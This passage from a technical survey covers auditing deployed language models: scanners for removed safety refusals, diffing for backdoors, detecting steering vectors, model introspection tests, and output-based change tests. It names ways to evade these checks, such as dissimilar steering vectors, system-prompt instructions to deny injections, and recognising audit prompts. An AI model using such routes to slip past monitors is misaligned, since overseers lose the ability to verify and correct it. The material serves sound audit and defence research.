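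Hurtado listed 273 checkpoints but had computing time to process only some of them. The main results come from 94, of which 57 had lost their refusals and 37 had ordinary modifications. The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation measurement and 0.90 for E₁.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that relies only on a model's activations. The scanner runs pairs of similar prompts, such as requests to build an explosive device and a birdhouse, and measures how clearly the activations separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, and the basic version needs no reference model.

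Messenger tested 14 models and classified each using thresholds set from the other 13. The scanner was right about 10, or 71%. With so few models, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%. It missed a fine-tuned Llama model that complied with 97% of harmful test requests, because the model's activations still separated the two kinds of prompt. Comparing the directions with those of a reference model didn't detect it either. But unlike a hash, the scanner's score changes little under quantisation. Storing Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights changed the score by at most 4.4%.

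*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs only model weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. The auditor fine-tunes several copies of a trusted base model, each on examples of one kind: compliance with harmful requests, refusals or ordinary help. The auditor then averages the resulting weight changes to get a harmful reference change, C, and a harmless one, N. TRACE finds the mixture of C and N that best fits the unknown weight change. The score is C's coefficient divided by the sum of both coefficients, so a best fit of 0.2C + 0.6N scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

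Bao and colleagues trained 760 checkpoints from four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, varying the share of harmful examples. TRACE ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly by that share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. Scores were much lower when the researchers kept the harmful prompts but replaced the answers with refusals, so TRACE responds to what the model learned to do and not just to the topic. Its AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across four test settings.

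By default, TRACE reads only two attention matrices in each layer, so it would miss the drug-name edit, which changes an MLP matrix.

Checks for altered safety training generally presume a trustworthy reference, and an owner who sets out to defeat them can do so.

### How many flags would be false

Scanners with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if few checkpoints are altered. Hurtado tested the combined score on model families left out of the calibration. It caught 90% of the altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Suppose a website that hosts models scans 10,000 checkpoints, of which 1 in 100 has lost its refusals:

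| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not altered | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,179 | 8,821 | 10,000 |

About 92% of the flags would be false. This estimate uses an 11% false-positive rate, which comes from only 37 checkpoints and has a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. Across that interval, the share of false flags would range from 77% to 96%. For at least half the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of unaltered checkpoints.

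A pass is more informative here, because it lowers the chance that a checkpoint is altered from 1% to about 0.1%. The scanner is therefore useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine more closely, and Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to manual review rather than automatic rejection. An auditor with other reasons for suspicion can give a flag more weight. If the chance of alteration were 50% before the scan, a flag would be right about 89% of the time.

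### Describing an unknown change

A scanner looks for one kind of change, but an auditor may receive a new version without knowing what changed. Model diffing means comparing two models to find out what is different. Several recent methods try to describe the difference in words.

Watch the Weights, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan introduced in 2025, first subtracts the earlier version's weights from the later version's. In each layer, it finds the directions that the new training writes most strongly into the residual stream. A rank-one edit has only one such direction, that of u. The method then looks for prompts whose activations align unusually well with each direction, and a language model describes what those prompts have in common.

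Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the method stopped up to 100% of requests with a trigger while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

The Activation Difference Lens, from Minder and colleagues, runs both versions of a model on the first few tokens of ordinary text, averages the difference in their activations, and translates that average into words. If the new training was about baking, the words may include "cake" even though the text had nothing to do with food.

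In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use only the models' next-token scores. They run both models on the same web text and list the tokens whose scores rose most at each position. They then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Suppose the two tokens with the largest rises are "cake" and "the" at one position, "oven" and "cake" at another, and "cake" and "run" at a third. "Cake" ranks first because it appears three times.

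A variant of Diff Mining groups tokens that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and about Python code comments, it produced one group of baking words and another of mostly programming words. On models with hidden biases, Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases.

Test models in this field are often unrealistically easy to interpret because researchers tend to train them on only one narrow topic, so traces of that topic turn up everywhere. Minder and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and their method did worse once the training data included unrelated text.

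Kocher and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on models trained on up to twice as much ordinary text as text on the topic. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture, and an AI agent guessed the topic more accurately from its list than from the other method's results. This partly answers the objection, but a commercial update may have dozens of aims, each accounting for less than a third of the training data.

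The drug-name edit concerns a single fact, so running Diff Mining on general web text would probably reveal little. An auditor should get better results from clinical notes, where the score for the new brand name should rise after mentions of the drug.

### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Earlier studies had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues put versions of all three through the same test. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, five backdoors, such as a fixed reply or a topic that the model worked into normal answers. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model that hid its behaviour better, which gave 12 settings. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

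The weight and activation methods produce directions in the residual stream, which a "lens" translates into words. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a direction as if the remaining layers did nothing. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers, and the J++-lens is a refined version of the J-lens. Applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12.

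Comparing activations or outputs could fail when a backdoored model behaved like the original on ordinary text, because both methods rely on traces the backdoor leaves when the model processes such text. Comparing weights still worked on these models, but it missed backdoors hidden by other modifications, which the other two methods could still find. An auditor with full access should therefore compare weights and either activations or outputs.

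The result of 11 out of 12 is probably too optimistic for a real audit. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it in long lists from every layer. A suspicious word also doesn't prove that the model misbehaves. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. Before reporting a backdoor, the auditor has to test whether the suspected trigger changes the model's answers.

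### Why run-time steering leaves no difference to find

The auditor can subtract a trusted copy of the summariser's version 1.0 weights from the version 1.1 weights to confirm that one matrix at layer 17 changed by the declared uvᵀ and that every other matrix is the same. Checking that the summaries now use the right brand name requires separate tests on notes. If the company had declared nothing, the auditor would still learn the edit's location and size, and could probably work out which drug it concerns.

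The same comparison would not reveal the brevity vector, because it is never added to a weight matrix. If the vector were the company's only change, every weight difference would be exactly zero. TRACE and Watch the Weights would have no change to analyse, and EditScope would have no edited matrix to read.

Methods that compare activations or outputs would also find nothing if the auditor loaded the weight files on a separate computer, because the vector and the code that applies it would still be on the company's server. Messenger explicitly excludes attacks that don't modify weights. Diff Mining could in principle detect the steering if the company let the auditor collect next-token scores from the live service, but only when the service was summarising notes of more than 1,500 words.

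The auditor could find the brevity push by subtracting one version's weights from the other's if the company stored it in the model, for example as a new bias term. As long as the company applies it only at run time, the auditor has to examine the running model's activations or its answers.

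## Detecting steering from inside the running model

When the hospital summariser's server adds the brevity vector to the residual stream at layer 12, every later layer receives the altered stream, so the steering leaves a trace while the request runs. How easy that trace is to detect depends on how much the activations vary without steering.

### How large the trace is

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, a paper they revised in 2026, treat detection as the problem of finding a known signal in noise. Suppose that the unsteered activations at one layer and token scatter around an average μ, and that the matrix Σ records how widely they scatter in each direction. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the best test for a known vector v calculates

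s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

where h is the observed activation. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot. Steering at strength α raises the average of s by α(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), while the standard deviation of s stays at √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For example, suppose v has length 3 and the activations have a variance of 4 in every direction. Then vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 9/4 and its square root is 1.5, so strength 1 gives a ratio of 1.5 and strength 2 gives 3. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of unsteered runs exceed it, the test detects about 20% of steered runs at strength 1, 75% at strength 2, and nearly all of them at strength 4. The ratio also depends on the direction of v. If the variance along v were 36 instead of 4, strength 1 would give a ratio of only 0.5.

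An outside detector therefore needs access to the activations and a baseline to compare them with. The best baseline comes from a reference model. The auditor runs the same text through it and subtracts its activations from those of the live service. This cancels the variation between notes, leaving the steering term αv and some rounding differences at layer 12, so even a weak vector should stand out. The auditor has to record the live activations directly, because the company could supply fingerprints from an unsteered run.

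A trained monitor can also detect an injected vector. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes adapters that read the activations of Qwen3-14B. The researchers added or subtracted a fixed random vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the adapters learned to distinguish the two cases, although nothing in the text indicated the difference. An audit would be harder because every example in this test contained an injection, the vector was always the same, and the researchers trained a separate monitor for each injection strength.

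### Asking the model

An auditor who can't read a model's activations might ask the model whether someone is steering it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), whose results the company published in October 2025. He made vectors for 50 random words by recording the activations for the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported the injection before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly.

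Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected vectors about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, so the true rate of false reports is probably below 3%. Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not increase affirmative answers, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the detections. But most injections went unreported, even when they visibly affected the answer. With a vector for "ocean", the model replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

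The explanation at the start of the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Reliability also varies between versions of the same model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. After that training, it reported 10.8% of injections at one strength and made no false reports. When the researchers removed the direction that represents refusal, the detection rate rose to 63.8% and the false-report rate to 7.3%. The researchers think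 the assistant's training teaches it to deny having thoughts, which suppresses both true and false reports. An auditor would therefore have to measure reliability separately for each version by injecting test vectors into a trusted copy.

If the model reports an injection, the auditor shouldn't rely on its description of the content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can notice an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and tend to make up common, concrete concepts. Lindsey saw something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When it wrongly claimed to detect a thought, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

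### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa asked whether training could make these reports reliable. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on vectors for 500 concepts. The training examples also included unsteered runs, random vectors, and prompts that named the wrong concept. They then tested each model on 121 new concepts.

Before training, the seven models detected at most 8.1% of the steering vectors. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported steering in the main test's unsteered runs, but Gemma 2 9B falsely reported it 4–6% of the time in a separate test of injection positions.

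As the formula predicts, detection rose sharply with strength. Gemma detected none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Detection also depended on how the researchers built the vector. The table compares vectors of equal length. Cosine similarity is 1 when a vector points in the same direction as the training vector for that concept and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

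| How the researchers built the vector | Cosine similarity to training vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
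| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The models had thus learned to recognise a family of directions rather than steering in general. A company that knew this could build its vector by a dissimilar method to avoid detection, as long as the vector still shortened the summaries. The injection point also affected the results. In Gemma, training worked for injections halfway through the model or later, but training with injections a quarter of the way through produced a model that claimed to detect steering in every run. If the summariser's model has 32 layers, layer 12 falls between these two points.

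The training also made the models worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. Applying Gemma's adapter at 90% of full strength preserved detection but raised its GSM8K score only to 33.2%.

Noticing a vector did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after the training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and garbled text doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. The training also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe even without steering. It complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with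 1% before.

Adding the detection adapter to the summariser would be an internal intervention, and would create a new version for the regulator to certify. The auditor could load the adapter into the live service only for an inspection, but anyone with enough access to do that could probably also read the serving code and record the activations, which would be better evidence.

### Unusual prompts that look like steering

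In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either ordinary or steered, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without recognising a change to its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) separated the two possibilities by adding a "gaslight" condition. The prompt told the model at length that it was obsessed with some concept and must bring it up in every reply, but the researchers injected nothing.

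Four of the five open models tested often mislabeled these prompts as injections. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives results for it and two of the other models when the only choices were "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Reported an injection when nothing had changed | With a vector injected | With the obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
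| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Suppose an auditor considers an injected vector and a prompt like this equally likely. If Gemma then reports an injection, the chance that a vector caused the report is only 18%.

Letting the models attribute injections to the prompt did not solve the problem. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2% of injections and attributed 37.6% to the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test isn't enough evidence of introspection, though they don't claim to have shown that models lack it. They couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

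The choice of layer may have made the two conditions harder to tell apart. Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength at which each model detected injections most accurately. For Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey got the best results by injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model. A vector added at layer 2 goes through nearly all the processing that the prompt does, so its effects may resemble those of an odd prompt.

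Lindsey does not appear to have published a reply, although Singh and colleagues thank him for feedback. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which came out two months before the critique, answers a different objection, that some vectors just push the model towards "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers steered from the first concept towards the second and when they steered the other way. If a push towards "yes" were the whole explanation, reversing it should have produced "no".

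Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, respond more directly. They kept the text fixed, injected a vector at one of ten token positions or not at all, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A model could not locate the change from a vague sense that the prompt was odd. Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection, because noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words.

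The models Zou and colleagues tested still gave many false positives. When nothing had been injected, they named a position 11% to 37% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 87% of the time with one set of labels. The researchers had also chosen the layer, strength and concepts that gave the best accuracy in earlier trials.

A detector of anything unusual could be useful to an auditor whether or not it counts as introspection, since an undeclared change to the system prompt is also a departure from the certified version. But legitimate inputs can be unusual too. If a hospital note quotes a long letter in which a patient keeps returning to one complaint, the model might report an injection even though the company had changed nothing.

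### What a report is worth in an audit

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the company has added an undeclared vector to the summariser. Suppose also that Lindsey's results for Opus 4.1 apply, and that the model falsely reports an injection 3% of the time. If the model denies any injection, the chance falls only to about 8%. If it reports one, the chance rises to 43%. A denial is therefore weak evidence that no vector was added, while a report is a good reason to investigate but not proof.

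Even these figures probably overstate how often the test would detect steering. Lindsey injected vectors for single words at the best layer he could find, and a brevity vector at layer 12 may be harder to notice. The auditor would also have to ask the question in a request that triggers the steering. The company could defeat the test by instructing the model in the system prompt to deny injections, or by filtering its answers.

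The question is even less useful once the regulator has approved steering. For long notes in version 1.1, the correct answer is "yes" whether the strength is the approved 4 or an unapproved 6.

A model's report can therefore prompt further checks but shouldn't count as audit evidence of steering. After a "yes", the auditor could rerun the request on the reference model, ask for the serving code and steering settings, and record the live activations. After a "no", the auditor should still carry out the planned checks.

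## Testing a deployed model through its outputs

A hospital that buys the summariser can send it notes and read the summaries, but can't read its weights or activations. This black-box access is often enough to detect that the service has changed, but not to establish whether the company added a steering vector, edited the weights or did something else.

### Why outputs can't identify the cause

Camargo proves this for a rule in the serving code that adjusts token scores just before the sampler picks a token. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to token w in some context, and let Q(w) be the probability that the company would prefer. Q can be any distribution that gives no probability to tokens P rules out completely. The rule adds

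s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

to the score of each token. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to 1, so adding s(w) to a score multiplies that token's probability by Q(w)/P(w). The product is P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which equals Q(w) and already sums to 1. A different model could produce Q from its own weights with no rule at all, and anyone who sees only outputs would get the same distribution from both systems.

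In the earlier example, the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" moved from 50% each to 80% and 20%. This formula gives the adjustments that caused the change as log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 for "yes" and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 for "no".

An auditor who knows the original odds can detect this change with few queries. If the auditor asks 20 times and raises an alarm at 15 or more "yes" answers, the original model triggers the alarm about 2% of the time and the changed system about 80% of the time. The auditor could not tell from further queries whether a rule or different weights caused the change.

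The proof shows only that a suitable rule exists. To imitate an arbitrary second model over a whole summary, the rule would need the ratio Q/P at every token, which could take as much computation as running that second model. The formal result covers only rules that act on token scores, though Camargo extends it informally to hidden prompts, retrieved documents and activation steering. He doesn't claim that any major provider secretly steers its models.

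Extra information, such as the token probabilities that some services report with the text, can sometimes help an auditor tell the two systems apart. If a service reported the probabilities from before the rule acted, the auditor would see a reported probability of 50% but an observed frequency of 80%, and would know that something had intervened after the model computed the probabilities.

### Comparing samples of text

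*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses a standard statistical test to check whether a deployed model has changed. The auditor gives the same prompts to a trusted reference model and to the service, samples several answers per prompt from each, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The published set-up uses 25 prompts, five in each of five languages, which ask the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The auditor collects ten 50-token answers per prompt.

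The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they differ. It then combines three averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (similarity within the reference set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If the averages were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, the result would be 0.22. Two samples from the same model should give a value near 0. To judge whether 0.22 is unusually large, a computer repeatedly shuffles the answers into two random groups and counts how often they give a value at least as high.

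With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against distortions such as quantisation, so it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test could not identify the cause, which might have been lower precision, a different prompt format or faulty software.

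These results showed that an outsider could check a commercial service at modest cost. Later work has found that the test is insensitive to small changes and tends to give false positives when a provider has changed only a permitted setting.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the one token the sampler picked. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this ten times for each of the two versions or dates they compare. For every token in the replies, they average its log probability in each group and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They then average those differences over all tokens.

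For example, suppose two tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 last week, and −0.62 and −1.10 this week. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.10, so the statistic is their average, 0.11. Rounding and batching make the log probabilities of an unchanged model fluctuate, so the auditor again shuffles the results to see how large a difference chance would produce.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of small model changes to test their method. They took five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all, by fine-tuning, training LoRAs, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In the table, a change counts as reliably detected if the average AUC was at least 0.9. The costs are calculated from each test's token count and the GPT-4.1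 prices the researchers used.

| Method | AUC over all variants | Smallest share of deleted weights reliably detected | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | 33 cents |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | 75 cents |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024, the smallest tested | 0.03 cents |

Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap. A stronger reason to use it is that it costs about a thousandth as much as either alternative, so an auditor can run it every hour.

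All three methods struggled with LoRAs. One training step moved the weights of a small Qwen model by a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with ordinary fine-tuning but only 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ with a LoRA, about 3,000 times less. The summariser's drug-name edit is also low-rank, and ROME keeps its effect on unrelated inputs small, so sending "x" might not reveal it. Asking for the drug's brand name directly would be a better test, because the first token of the reply would then depend on the edit.

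A test that sends only the letter "x" would miss the brevity vector, which acts only on long notes. The auditor should instead send a long note and request the first token of its summary. With notes of about 2,000 tokens, 20 requests would cost around 12 cents. Even then, the vector might barely affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer, while leaving the opening tokens unchanged.

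The test requires log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. A provider could also evade the test by recognising its one-letter prompt and answering it from an unmodified model.

### Changes in live services

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year on each unchanged endpoint, so they reported a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold makes false alarms rare, but many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory would not meet it.

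Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes involved models with openly published weights. A provider can alter the copy of an open model that it serves, even though users may assume they know what they are getting.

The researchers describe how four providers responded, and none confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think the provider probably made a superficial change to its tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. An auditor who took that alarm as evidence of a new model would probably have been wrong.

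### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for more than a month. None was a deliberate change to the model. From 5 August, one fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

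Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other was a compiler bug that could make the software skip the most likely next token. Anthropic corrected the faults in stages during September.

Users noticed the decline first, but Anthropic could not initially distinguish the complaints it received in August from ordinary variation in user feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good final answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

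An auditor who scored only the final answers would probably have missed the faults too. Tracking log probabilities hourly would have made them hard to detect at first. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, an auditor sending one request an hour encounters it about once every five days, and a single odd result barely changes a daily average. At 16%, about four of the day's 24 requests would have encountered it.

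The case also shows that finding the cause of a problem can be much harder than detecting it. Anthropic had the weights, code and logs, and still took weeks to separate the three causes. A hospital that saw only the model's answers would have had little chance of doing so.

### When a permitted change looks like a substitution

An output test can also wrongly indicate that an honest provider has substituted a different model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this error in coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. A provider can legitimately switch the model's reasoning mode, adjust its sampler or add a system prompt without changing its weights. Earlier tests compare the service with only one reference configuration, so any of these changes may look like a different model.

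The researchers ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. Honest services that had switched reasoning off failed every audit by three earlier methods, including model equality testing. The researchers' own measurements of the agent's behaviour also led to false accusations when compared with the default configuration alone, and the average rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. The larger sample made it easier to detect a real but permitted difference between the configurations.

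When the margin around the reference was wide enough to pass every honest service, the test detected only 26.3% of all substitutes and none of the three altered versions of the model. Those versions were 1.7 to 3.1 standardised units from the default, closer than honest services in three permitted configurations, which were 4.6 to 13.5 units away.

CertClaim tests the service against a list of authorised configurations. The auditor first runs the claimed model in each configuration to learn how it behaves. For each one, the auditor then calculates a p-value, which is the probability of evidence at least this unusual if the service were using that configuration. CertClaim rejects the provider's claim only if the evidence rules out every configuration on the list.

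A single configuration must also explain all the evidence. If the auditor has evidence from both the agent's way of working and its choice of tokens, CertClaim doubles the smaller p-value in each row, because a low value is more likely to occur by chance when there are two p-values.

| Authorised configuration | Way of working | Choice of tokens | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
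| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

Each kind of evidence on its own fits one of the configurations, but neither configuration fits both kinds. The largest combined p-value is 0.002, so CertClaim rejects the claim at the 5% level.

Lu and colleagues prove that a test at this level wrongly flags an honest provider at most 5% of the time, however much evidence the auditor collects. The proof assumes that the provider uses one authorised configuration throughout the audit and that the auditor's trial runs are a fair sample of how the honest service behaves.

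CertClaim was then tested in 18 settings, with eight claimed models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest services, it detected 97.0% of substitutes on average. Its false-positive rate was acceptable in all 18 settings, compared with 12 for the best earlier method and one for model equality testing. This criterion was lenient, because a setting passed unless the evidence clearly showed a rate above 5%. In one setting that passed, CertClaim flagged 7.1% of honest services.

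Some of the substitute models had altered weights, but none used steering vectors. One was a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed, a more drastic change than the summariser's drug-name edit. The agent's behaviour alone was enough to reveal this substitution in 22.5% of audits that used one batch of tasks and in all audits that used four. CertClaim mostly missed mixtures of the coding model Devstral and its predecessor when Devstral contributed at least 75% of the weights, because these mixtures behaved almost exactly like Devstral.

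A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the audit. Part of CertClaim's evidence comes from short prompts sent outside the coding tasks. When the researchers simulated a provider that answered half of these prompts with the genuine model, detection of two subtle substitutes fell to 15% and 10%. A simple classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of later audits when the tasks were invented, but at most 1.1% when they were real problems from the same software projects as other users' requests. An auditor of the summariser should therefore use real notes from the hospital, with patients' details removed, and mix them with ordinary traffic.

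For the summariser, the list would contain the eight approved combinations of steering strength and drug-name edit. A company could move from strength 2 to strength 4 without announcing it and still pass, because both are on the list. Lu and colleagues also prove that adding configurations to the list can only lower the best achievable detection rate. The company should therefore declare which configuration is active, so the auditor can test for only that one.

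The auditor also needs a trustworthy source for the trial runs. For closed models, Lu and colleagues envisage using the developer's own service. This can detect changes made by a reseller but not by the developer, because the developer's undeclared steering vector would affect the trial runs too. A regulator can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the certified version.

### How long an audit stays valid

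Even an accurate audit describes the service only on the day of the test. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined whether such results remain accurate for that long when a provider runs the model and can change it.

Facchini asked language models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. Each run covered 216 combinations, repeated 25 times, making 5,400 requests. He ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and made 248,400 requests in all.

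By the second audit, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service the auditor had used. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. In 2025 it had favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested. The figure was 0.37 a year later and 0.38 five weeks after that.

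The nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 had changed as a group (p = 0.005), but no individual change was significant in his stricter analysis, which corrected for multiple tests and treated each founder's name as a single unit. The 2025 responses also lacked a record of which model had produced them, so he can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the serving software or something else. He repeated the test only once for each 2026 model, so the normal variation between runs is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while its name stayed the same.

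All 16 runs of the original pitch, across models from five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the measured size and form of the bias could change. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who were funded, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

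Facchini also read the policies and contracts of six companies that provide or host models. Their stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where he could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice and gave three.

Providers made some changes without retiring a model. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. If the summariser's maker rented its language model, a similar switch could replace the certified version without any action by the maker.

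Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that rely on a provider's model:

1. Use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
2. Repeat the audit after a retirement notice, a redirection or a change in the identifier that the service returns.
3. Measure the decision as well as the amount, because a bias can move from one to the other.
4. Keep the exact prompts, their version and the scoring rules, so that a change in the test can't pass for a change in the model.

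These routines suit the summariser with small adjustments. The hospital should track omitted allergies as well as the length of summaries, because a new version could improve one and worsen the other. The second routine depends on the provider announcing the change or returning a new identifier. A cheap hourly test could detect some of the changes that the provider makes without doing either, and an alarm could prompt a full audit.

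### The access needed to find the cause

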